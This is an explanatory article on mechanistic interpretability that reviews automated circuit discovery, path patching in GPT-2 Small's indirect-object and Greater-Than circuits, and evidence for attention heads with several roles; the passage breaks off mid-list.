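# From discovered circuits to human-understandable algorithms

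## What circuit discovery returns and what it leaves unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets a network's parameters automatically, so developers can build a capable language model without knowing what procedure those parameters carry out. In circuit discovery, one of the field's main methods, a researcher picks a narrow behaviour of a model, such as finishing a sentence with a plausible year, and searches for its circuit, the small part of the network responsible for it. Since 2023 researchers have had software that does much of the searching and returns a set of parts and the connections between them. To get from there to an algorithm, a series of steps that a person could read and follow, somebody still has to find out what each part does and how the parts together produce the answer.

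*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what its pieces do, and validating the descriptions. According to the paper, description is the least formulaic stage of circuit work. Researchers guess what a piece does, design a custom experiment to test the guess, revise it, and usually publish only the final explanation.

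### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. At each token position it holds a vector of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of that encoding and every output added so far. It is a shared channel between components and does no processing of its own. What a component adds in layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 11 unless something in between cancels it.

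Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads, the first kind, move information from one position to another. For position $i$, a head's output is $h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ come from the head's query-key part, which compares positions to determine where the head attends. The output-value part, the matrix product $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, so a picture of where a head attends doesn't show what it contributes.

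The other kind of component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately and passes the stream through a layer of nonlinear units called neurons. MLPs have been harder to understand, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and called this omission a major weakness of the work.

A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers instead study features, which are directions in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes on a given input) that are each meant to stand for one concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations through a very wide middle layer in which only a few units are active at once. Each unit in that layer gives one feature. A transcoder has the same structure but learns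 to reproduce the next layer's activations from the current ones, so its features approximate a step of computation. The reconstructions lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted a 16-million-feature dictionary into GPT-4, and the model's language-modelling loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found sparse-autoencoder features no better than plain neurons for locating a task's causal variables.

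### Graphs, ablation and faithfulness

To search for a circuit, researchers treat the model as a computational graph $G$. Its nodes are components, and its edges are the direct paths from one component's output to another's input. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph of $G$. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, where all later components can use it directly, so the number of edges grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in circuit research, has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, but its graph has about 32,000 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

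The basic experiment, ablation, removes a component's contribution to see what changes. Setting the contribution to zero is crude because zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never normally receive. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead used the component's average output over similar prompts. Activation patching substitutes the component's activation from another prompt, usually a "corrupted" one that resembles the original but calls for a different answer. An experimenter can patch a whole node, which affects everything downstream, or a single edge, which affects only one recipient.

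Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that averaging and patching both delete the information that varies between prompts and preserve whatever stays constant. A circuit found this way therefore explains a contrast between two sets of prompts and leaves out the mechanisms the model uses on both.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula $f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$, where $m$ measures performance on the task, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the circuit's components ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it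 does no better than the ablated baseline. Scores can also be above 1 or below 0. Miller and colleagues found that the score for the same circuit can change a lot with the ablation method, even with choices that look minor, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of how it was measured. Faithfulness is also only one kind of check. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports recovered behaviour, overlap of components and sufficiency under ablation separately, because they need not agree.

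### The workflow and the step that ACDC automates

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked back over several hand-made circuit analyses and found the same three steps in them:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
2. Choose the granularity of the graph: whole heads and MLP blocks, say, or individual neurons.
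3. Patch repeatedly, removing as many components and connections as possible while the behaviour survives.

Researchers then repeat the steps with a slightly different dataset or granularity until they are satisfied with their explanation of the components.

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates step 3. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the activation passed along the edge with the one from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much further this moves the output from the full model's. By default, it measures this distance with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the divergence increases by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes the edge; otherwise it keeps it. A higher threshold gives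 a smaller graph.

The example in the paper's abstract is Greater-Than, a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already analysed by hand in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. The metric is the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones, and the corrupted prompts change the start year to one ending in 01. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges.

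The reduction is impressive, but it comes from one run at one threshold. When Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated the hand-found edges from the rest, it got 0.853 out of a possible 1 on Greater-Than using KL divergence. Using the probability difference, the metric for the 68-edge run, it got 0.461. They concede that the method is sensitive to such settings and tends to miss components that work against the behaviour, so that even step 3 is not fully automatic. The hand-found circuits are also a shaky standard for comparison, since the people who found them often reported gaps in their own understanding. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in a set of course notes titled *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, call the results relatively poor. Atkinson sees the paper's value in its framing of circuit discovery as a task that can be automated and evaluated against known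 circuits.

Later methods mostly changed how to score an edge, for instance by estimating its effect from gradients instead of running a separate experiment for each one, but they still output a subgraph. Conmy and colleagues state explicitly that interpretation comes afterwards, when the researcher forms and tests hypotheses about what each node does. Conmy and colleagues leave automating that work to future research.

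### What a reader of the 68 edges still does not know

The 68 edges alone show a route from an early MLP through attention heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs and the output, but not which token the heads attend to or what they copy from it. It also remains unclear whether the late MLPs raise the logits of valid years or lower those of invalid ones, and whether two MLPs do the same job. The count of five component types relies on groups that Hanna and colleagues had already defined. Since the corrupted prompts use the same sentence template, the graph probably omits whatever makes GPT-2 produce a two-digit number at all.

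Hanna and colleagues worked out much of this by hand. The heads in the circuit attend to the start year and write it into the residual stream at the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of later years. MLP 11 does much the same but favours roughly the first fifty years after the start. MLP 8 acts mostly through the other three. The researchers write that they "cannot provide a conclusive answer" to how the MLPs turn one number into a preference for larger ones.

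### Components, roles and algorithms

Three different results are easy to confuse, partly because papers tend to describe all of this work as recovering "human-understandable algorithms". Localization identifies the components and connections that matter for a behaviour. A role label briefly states what one component does, such as "copies the start year to the end of the sentence". A written algorithm connects the roles by setting out, in order, the steps that lead to the output and the intermediate quantities that pass between them.

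More recent work separates finding a circuit from explaining it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists localizing nodes and interpreting each component as separate steps of the usual workflow. Projects that try to automate explanation, such as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), take a finished circuit as input.

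Localization alone lets a person predict the effect of deletions, which helps in deciding where to intervene. When Hanna and colleagues fed corrupted prompts to everything outside their circuit, the model kept a probability difference of 72.7%, against 81.7% normally. When they fed the same prompts to the circuit instead and left the rest of the model alone, the difference fell to −36.6%. But localization gives little basis for predicting what the model will do on new prompts, even close variants of the old ones. Rai and colleagues built variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. Only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither.

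One-way transfer may only mean that one variant uses a larger version of the same mechanism, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge, so the count doesn't show that 93 pairs rely on different mechanisms. Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They ran circuit discovery on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the addition and 0.70 on the boxes, while the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. So a faithful edge list doesn't even show how many mechanisms it contains.

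Role labels support predictions about content that the edge list does not. If the heads in the Greater-Than circuit carry the start year, then patching in their activations from a sentence about 1760 should make GPT-2 favour endings above 60, whatever year the prompt gives. Labels can also help predict a model's mistakes. No label in the circuit concerns the order of events, so a reader could have guessed that GPT-2 would wrongly favour later years on prompts of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". Hanna and colleagues tested such prompts and found that it does, through the same circuit. The labels are less help in predicting when GPT-2 will use the circuit. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where favouring later years would be correct, GPT-2 always repeats 32 and uses entirely different heads and MLPs.

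A written algorithm should let a person work out the model's answer to a new input without running the model. Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to end a sentence does this in three steps, each carried out by a class of heads. For the Greater-Than task, one might write "read the start year, then raise the probability of every two-digit number above it." This gets the cutoff right but misses the drop in probability that GPT-2 shows fifteen to twenty years after the start, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties tend to last in its training text. It also restates the task instead of explaining the mechanism. The MLPs might compare numbers in some general way, or they might look up a memorised list of later years for each start year. Hanna and colleagues suspect something in between, but their evidence did not settle the question. GPT-2's failures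 on "less than" and "equal to" are evidence against a general method for comparing numbers.

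## Working out by hand what each component does

In 2022, before automated search tools such as ACDC, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small by hand and labeled each head with its role. The circuit performs a task they called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. A person could get this right by listing the names so far, crossing out any that has appeared twice and giving the one that remains, and Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 Small does roughly the same.

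They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with common first names, places and objects, putting the two names in either order. Their metric was the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. This metric compares only the two names. The model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the task at 79.7%, presumably because it counts any other top prediction as a mistake. The analysis therefore covers why the model ranks Mary above John, but not why it predicts a name there at all.

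According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), Wang and colleagues also narrowed the graph by leaving out the MLP blocks, and they treated the same head at two token positions as two separate nodes.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for earlier heads that feed into the ones they had already found. Patching a head's whole output doesn't separate its direct effect on the answer from its effect through later heads, so they designed path patching, which measures the effect of one sender head on chosen receivers. A receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head.

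The method needs two prompts. One is the original, and the other has the same sentence structure but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and neither of the first two is the obvious answer. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, taking the sender's output from the altered prompt and freezing every other attention head at its original output. Record what the receiver would now get.
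3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

The freezing in step 2 blocks every route through another attention head but leaves routes through MLPs open, so a "direct" effect here means one that involves no other head. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

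*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes path patching as a formalism for localization claims. Wang and colleagues had to design other experiments to find out what information passes from sender to receiver.

### The heads that write the answer

"Head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits at the last token of the prompt. Patching three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally raise it, favouring the right name. Patching two others (10.7 and 11.10) greatly increased it, so they normally lower it.

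Wang and colleagues first checked where the three helpful heads attend and found that, on average, 0.59 of their attention from the last token went to the indirect object. This suggested that the heads pick out the right name and copy whatever they attend to, but an attention pattern is evidence only that they pick out the name.

They tested whether these heads copy the names they attend to by comparing, on 500 samples, how much a head attends to a name with how strongly its output raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81 for both the subject and the indirect object, indicating that the heads copy whichever name they attend to.

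The other test uses the head's output-value matrix $W_O W_V$ and ignores its attention pattern altogether. Take the residual stream $x_t$ at a name token $t$, just after the first MLP, and compute

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(W_O W_V x_t),$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. This gives the logits that the head would produce alone if it put all of its attention on that name. The copy score is the share of samples, out of 1,000, in which the name is among the top five logits. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads.

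Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are negative name movers, which have the same attention pattern as the name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the output-value matrix and repeated the test, these two heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers help the model hedge and avoid a heavy loss when it is wrong. The two heads also lower the logit of the correct next token on repeated random text, so their function is not limited to this task.

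### The heads that steer the name movers

If the name movers copy whatever they attend to, the choice between Mary and John depends on which name they attend to. A head's attention is computed from a query at the position where it writes, here the last token, and keys at the positions it reads. Mary appears early in the sentence, before any name has repeated, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that the key there probably contains little about the task. They therefore focused on the query.

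Path patching into the name movers' queries picked out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to Mary and more to the first "John". They named the four S-inhibition heads, with S for subject, because they normally reduce attention to the subject.

That label describes an effect but doesn't specify what the heads transmit. On average, they put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". They could be passing on the name's identity ("avoid John") or the position of its first occurrence ("avoid the name in that place"). Both signals have the same result on ordinary prompts, so no amount of data from such prompts would distinguish them.

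Wang and colleagues separated them with changed prompts. They took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these prompts and patched them into the run on the original, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For example:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name, but its first occurrence is in the other place.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" repeats the other name, with its first occurrence in the original place.
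- "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keeps the place and has a repeated name unrelated to the original pair.

The resulting logit differences were as follows. A negative number means the model now prefers John.

| Repeated name in the changed prompt | First occurrence in the original place | First occurrence in the other place |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
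| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the position reverses the answer, whereas changing the identity only weakens the preference. Wang and colleagues fitted the logit difference with $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other one, and $S_{tok}$ is 1 for the same name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. Both hypotheses were right, but position counts more than twice as much as identity. The attention pattern alone would probably have suggested that identity matters more, since the heads attend to the word "John" itself.

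The form of the position signal is less clear. Wang and colleagues lengthened the beginning of the patched-in sentences while keeping the same distance between the two occurrences of the subject, and the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after). This suggests that the signal encodes a relative position, such as "so many tokens back". The researchers concede in the discussion under the companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, that they have little evidence for this.

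### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but transmit the position of the first. Some earlier head must therefore have put that position into the residual stream at the second "John". Path patching into the value inputs of the S-inhibition heads identified four candidates. Two of them, heads 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues called these duplicate-token heads.

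The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". This is the usual attention pattern of an induction head, a type of head researchers knew from earlier work. In text of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the logit of B as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head, which has already copied information about A to the position of B. Wang and colleagues looked for previous-token heads by patching into the induction heads' keys at "went". They found 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token.

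To see whether the labels hold outside the sentence templates, they ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to the earlier occurrence. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so these attention patterns can't be a by-product of the templates.

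The induction label is still misleading here. An induction head would normally promote "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help choose between the names. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from prompts with a changed position. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Using prompts with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The induction heads in this circuit therefore supply a position, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

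An early version of the study nearly missed these heads. According to the companion post, the researchers first ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary task prompts. Ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads this way had little effect, because all of those prompts repeated a name and so the average still carried the information that a name was repeated. For the published version, they averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names instead.

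Three more heads fit their labels less clearly. Path patching into the keys of the S-inhibition heads identified heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which Wang and colleagues describe as "fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads. Head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on "went". Head 0.10 failed the random-token test, and the researchers saw it attend to earlier occurrences of names only when they read its attention patterns on web text.

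Even for heads 0.1 and 3.0, Wang and colleagues say they left out some checks "due to time constraints". They did not test whether the heads' query-key matrix detects repeated tokens in general, or whether their output-value matrix copies positional information. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded discussion with three of the researchers, Nanda lists both repeat detection and the encoding of the position signal among problems for others to take up.

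### Heads that take over after an ablation

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that seem to do the same thing. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three they had found at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads were now writing the answer. The negative name movers had also weakened, and one of them, 10.7, now increased the logit difference.

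They labelled eight of the replacements backup name movers, choosing heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. They call this choice arbitrary. Four of the heads behave much like ordinary name movers even before the ablation. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and another attends more to the first "John". In the main text they describe the last head, 9.7, as copying the subject of the clause, but in the appendix they describe it as writing negatively. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

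Path patching had already shown that the name movers are the heads with the largest direct effect on the right answer, but anyone who had only ablated them would have concluded that they hardly matter.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Ablating every head outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's performance. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should leave the two with similar scores. The scores were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but a greedy search for the worst cases found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. To test minimality, they looked for a set of other heads to remove before removing each head in the circuit. For every head, they found a set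 where this last removal changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar. A smaller circuit without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, but did worse on completeness.

These figures come from runs that left the MLPs intact. Ablating every MLP after the first pushed the model's logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit depends on components that have no label. The division of labour may also be specific to this model. In a list of follow-up projects on Nanda's page, Conmy, one of the researchers, says GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does the task through a composition of MLPs.

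### The cost, and what a label needs

Published accounts describe the effort this work takes mostly in general terms. Conmy and colleagues write of "considerable effort and intuition", and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* says that each study takes substantial time and several researchers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which applied similar methods to the much larger model Chinchilla, calls identifying and classifying nodes by hand "very labor intensive" and leaves much of the circuit undiscovered. The companion post gives a time for one small part of the indirect-object study. With the circuit already known, one researcher spent an hour thinking before finding prompts that make the model fail.

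*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that the results depend on subjective choices about which components to test. A fixed list of checks removes some of that freedom. For an attention head, Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest this one:

- Patch the path from the head to a specific receiver, at a stated token position.
- Average the head's attention over many prompts and give the number.
- Test what the head writes separately from where it attends, and compare it with an average head.
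- If two kinds of information could explain the effect, build prompts that change one and keep the other.
- Run the head on text outside the templates, such as random tokens or web pages.
- Ablate the head alone and together with similar heads, then check whether others take over.

The name movers do well on these checks. The S-inhibition heads pass the fourth check better than any other class, but Wang and colleagues could not explain why these heads attend to the second "John". There is no direct test of what the duplicate-token heads write.

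Most mistakes in labelling components come from stopping the analysis too early. An attention pattern is easy to plot and read, but name movers and negative name movers have the same pattern and do opposite things. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's attention weights substantially without changing its predictions. But in the paper's own results, whether the most-attended token was the right one usually predicted whether the model would succeed. On more deeply nested structures, the top token no longer predicted success, but attention to other tokens had increased, so the full pattern was still informative.

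A head's direct effect on the logits is also easy to mistake for its function. After Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, some of the heads that directly favoured the right name were S-inhibition heads. Someone labelling heads by direct effect would have called these name movers too, although their main role is to steer other heads. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was only 0.24.

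Labels based on a single template or dataset may not hold elsewhere. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in another small model, Pythia-160M, as a previous-token head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* checked it on 150 passages of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

Using 15 templates, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but averaging over them hides differences. The logit difference varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 40%. The companion post doesn't explain this variation, though the researchers suspect that each template uses a slightly different circuit. The names in the prompt also affect the result. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a post by the blogger ronakrm, reports running GPT-2 Small on all nine million or so prompts that fit the original templates in one name order. The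 model gave the subject a higher logit than the indirect object in 1.348% of them, and these failures clustered on particular names. With Lisa as the subject and Katie as the indirect object, the average logit difference was about 0.02, compared with 1.8 for other indirect objects, a gap that the seven role labels give no reason to expect.

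## Attention heads with more than one role

Wang and colleagues called head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small a name mover because it copied names in their prompts. Other researchers later studied how the same model completes acronyms, writing "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer" and the letters "CE", and they called head 9.9 a letter mover. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists the published labels for both circuits and for the Greater-Than circuit. Seven heads have labels from two of the three studies:

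| Head | Indirect objects | Greater-Than | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | previous token | | fuzzy previous token |
| 5.5, 6.9 | induction | year identification | |
| 5.8 | induction | | information bridge |
| 8.11 | | year identification | letter mover |
| 9.9 | name mover | | letter mover |

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 each have two nearly identical labels. For the other five heads, the table doesn't show whether the two labels describe two functions or one. For example, copying a name and copying a capital letter could both be cases of copying whatever the head attends to.

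Researchers call a head polysemantic, or multi-role, if it performs different functions in different contexts. A label based on one task can also mislead when a head has only one function, because that function may be more general than one can see from that task, or the head may behave as the label says only on some inputs. These problems need different remedies.

### How many heads have several roles

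Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how common multi-role heads are in GPT-2 Small. For each layer, they joined the outputs of its twelve heads end to end into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Each feature direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ therefore has twelve slices, one per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

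$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

A value near 1 means that head $k$ writes feature $i$ almost alone. For each of the model's 144 heads, one of the researchers took the ten features with the highest values, looked at the text that activates them, and judged whether the features belonged together.

In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were related. Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, 4 had features that fell into exactly two groups, and the remaining 118 had a wider mixture. Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. Counting the 8 heads with one or two exceptions as single-role would lower this to about 85%.

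The researchers also checked one head, 10.2, without using autoencoder features. Its top features had suggested that it copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completes the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 changed the model's loss the most on both tasks. This is good evidence that the head has two roles, but it is evidence about only one head out of 130.

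Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that ten features is a small sample. If a head has one prominent role and several minor ones, all ten features could reflect the prominent role. Ranking by $h_{i,k}$ also favours features that come from a single head, so it is likely to miss features that several heads write together. These omissions would make heads look simpler than they are, so the researchers describe their count of multi-role heads as a lower bound.

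That seems too strong, because the method can also err in the other direction. Whether ten features "belong together" depends on how broad a category the reader allows. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general context of a passage and favour words that suit it. The annotator counted it as a multi-role head because some of the contexts were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say it could plausibly be a single-role "context" head.

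### Unrelated functions in one head

The evidence that a head has unrelated functions is stronger when researchers measure the head's effect on ordinary text. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that move one step along an ordered sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "first" to "second". Their test resembles Wang and colleagues' copy score, but checks whether a token's successor scores higher than every other member of its sequence. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

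This test covers only ordered sequences, so it can't show what else a head does. To find out, the researchers took the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, and ran the model on 128 random passages of 512 tokens each. At every position, they replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then used fixed rules to sort the cases where the head had helped. For example, a case counted as acronym completion if the last letter of the correct token matched the first letter of the word the head attended to most.

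Succession accounted for about 38% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completed acronyms, such as the "MT" in an abbreviation of "Microsoft Test Manager", copied earlier tokens, and favoured later members of a sequence that were not the immediate successor ("greater than" behaviour). About 29% of the reduction fell into none of these categories. Gould and colleagues examined the head's weights and found a general bias towards later members of a sequence, so succession and "greater than" behaviour may well share a mechanism. Acronym completion is harder to explain that way, and the researchers base their claim of two clearly distinct behaviours on succession and acronyms.

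An attention head can have two roles within a single prompt. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes the circuit a small model uses to predict repeated argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Head 1.4 in this circuit acts as an approximate previous-token head in one part of the prompt and as an induction head in another.

Follow-up experiments on head 1.4 showed that at least three of its attention patterns matter to the model's predictions. The experimenters changed the head's attention at one position so that it attended only to the start of the text. This cut the share of correct top predictions from 93% to 25% on prompts that need induction, from 100% to 4% on prompts where the head normally attends from one line's indentation to a deeper one, and from 100% to 80% on prompts that use the previous token. Changing the attention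 at other positions had little effect.

Those are small research models, but *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older commercial model from Anthropic. Earlier work had identified it as one of the heads that track the length of the current line. It does this by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, it also attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776 (which the model receives as "1" and "776") and between the pieces of a long word.

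Different tokens can produce similar activations, so Luger and colleagues checked whether the head's activations differ between the three situations. They collected its queries, keys and outputs where it had the largest effect, and used principal component analysis to project each set onto the few directions in which it varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. They treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, since the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that determine attention. A more direct test, which they leave to future work, would be to construct three heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original.

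An attention head can combine unrelated functions, and later components can still tell them apart, because the head can write the output of each function in a different direction. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later components can distinguish its meanings only by using the activity of other neurons.

### One general function behind a narrow label

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a "negative name mover", which suggests that it acts on names and works against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall and colleagues, later gave a more general description, in which the head attends to an earlier token that the model is already likely to repeat and lowers that token's logit, whether or not it is a name.

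Kissane and colleagues found features in GPT-2 Small that match copy suppression. Earlier occurrences of a token activate these features, which lower that token's logit. Head 10.7 contributes most to them. Copy suppression would also explain why the negative name movers weakened when Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, since they would have had less of a prediction to suppress.

The task can affect how a head is labeled. In the indirect-object circuit of another model, Pythia-160M, head 9.5 is called a "negative copy suppression head" and head 8.9 a "positive" one. The descriptions collected in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* attribute the same mechanism to both heads, but head 9.5 suppresses the correct name and head 8.9 suppresses the incorrect one. "Positive" and "negative" therefore describe the mechanism's effect on this task.

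Luger and colleagues describe a case in Claude Haiku 3.5 where the general function was much harder to identify. One head was known to select the correct option in multiple-choice questions, yet none of the general-text examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was active on text such as sentiment classification and dialogue, and in each case it copied something that the model had marked as relevant and was about to mention.

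The features involved differed completely from one example to the next, as they would in a head with more than one role. To see whether the head distinguishes them, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found various features for "this is the relevant content" that are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream but close together in the head's keys. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-length head, its nearest neighbours were all about years.

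Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head has a single role, though they looked at only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the role precisely enough to test it. If they are right, a list of the head's top features would wrongly suggest that it has several roles. Some of Kissane and colleagues' 118 heads could also have a single role but appear to have several, which is another reason to doubt that their 90% is a lower bound.

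### Labels that hold on some inputs

Head 2.6 of Pythia-160M attends most to the previous token on only 42% of general-text passages. It is the only head labeled as a previous-token head in the published indirect-object circuit for that model, and the account of the circuit's induction heads depends on it. The label may still be right for the indirect-object prompts, since the 42% figure comes from other text. The figure also doesn't show what the head does on the other 58% of passages. The head may have a second role, or it may do a general job that often happens to involve the previous token.

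The same paper, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examines a larger group of labels on the task for which researchers originally gave them. LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, can complete prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, … Box F contains the". An earlier study had labelled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", which attend to the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. The re-examination applied three measures to each head over 500 examples:

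- how often the head attended most strongly to the correct object;
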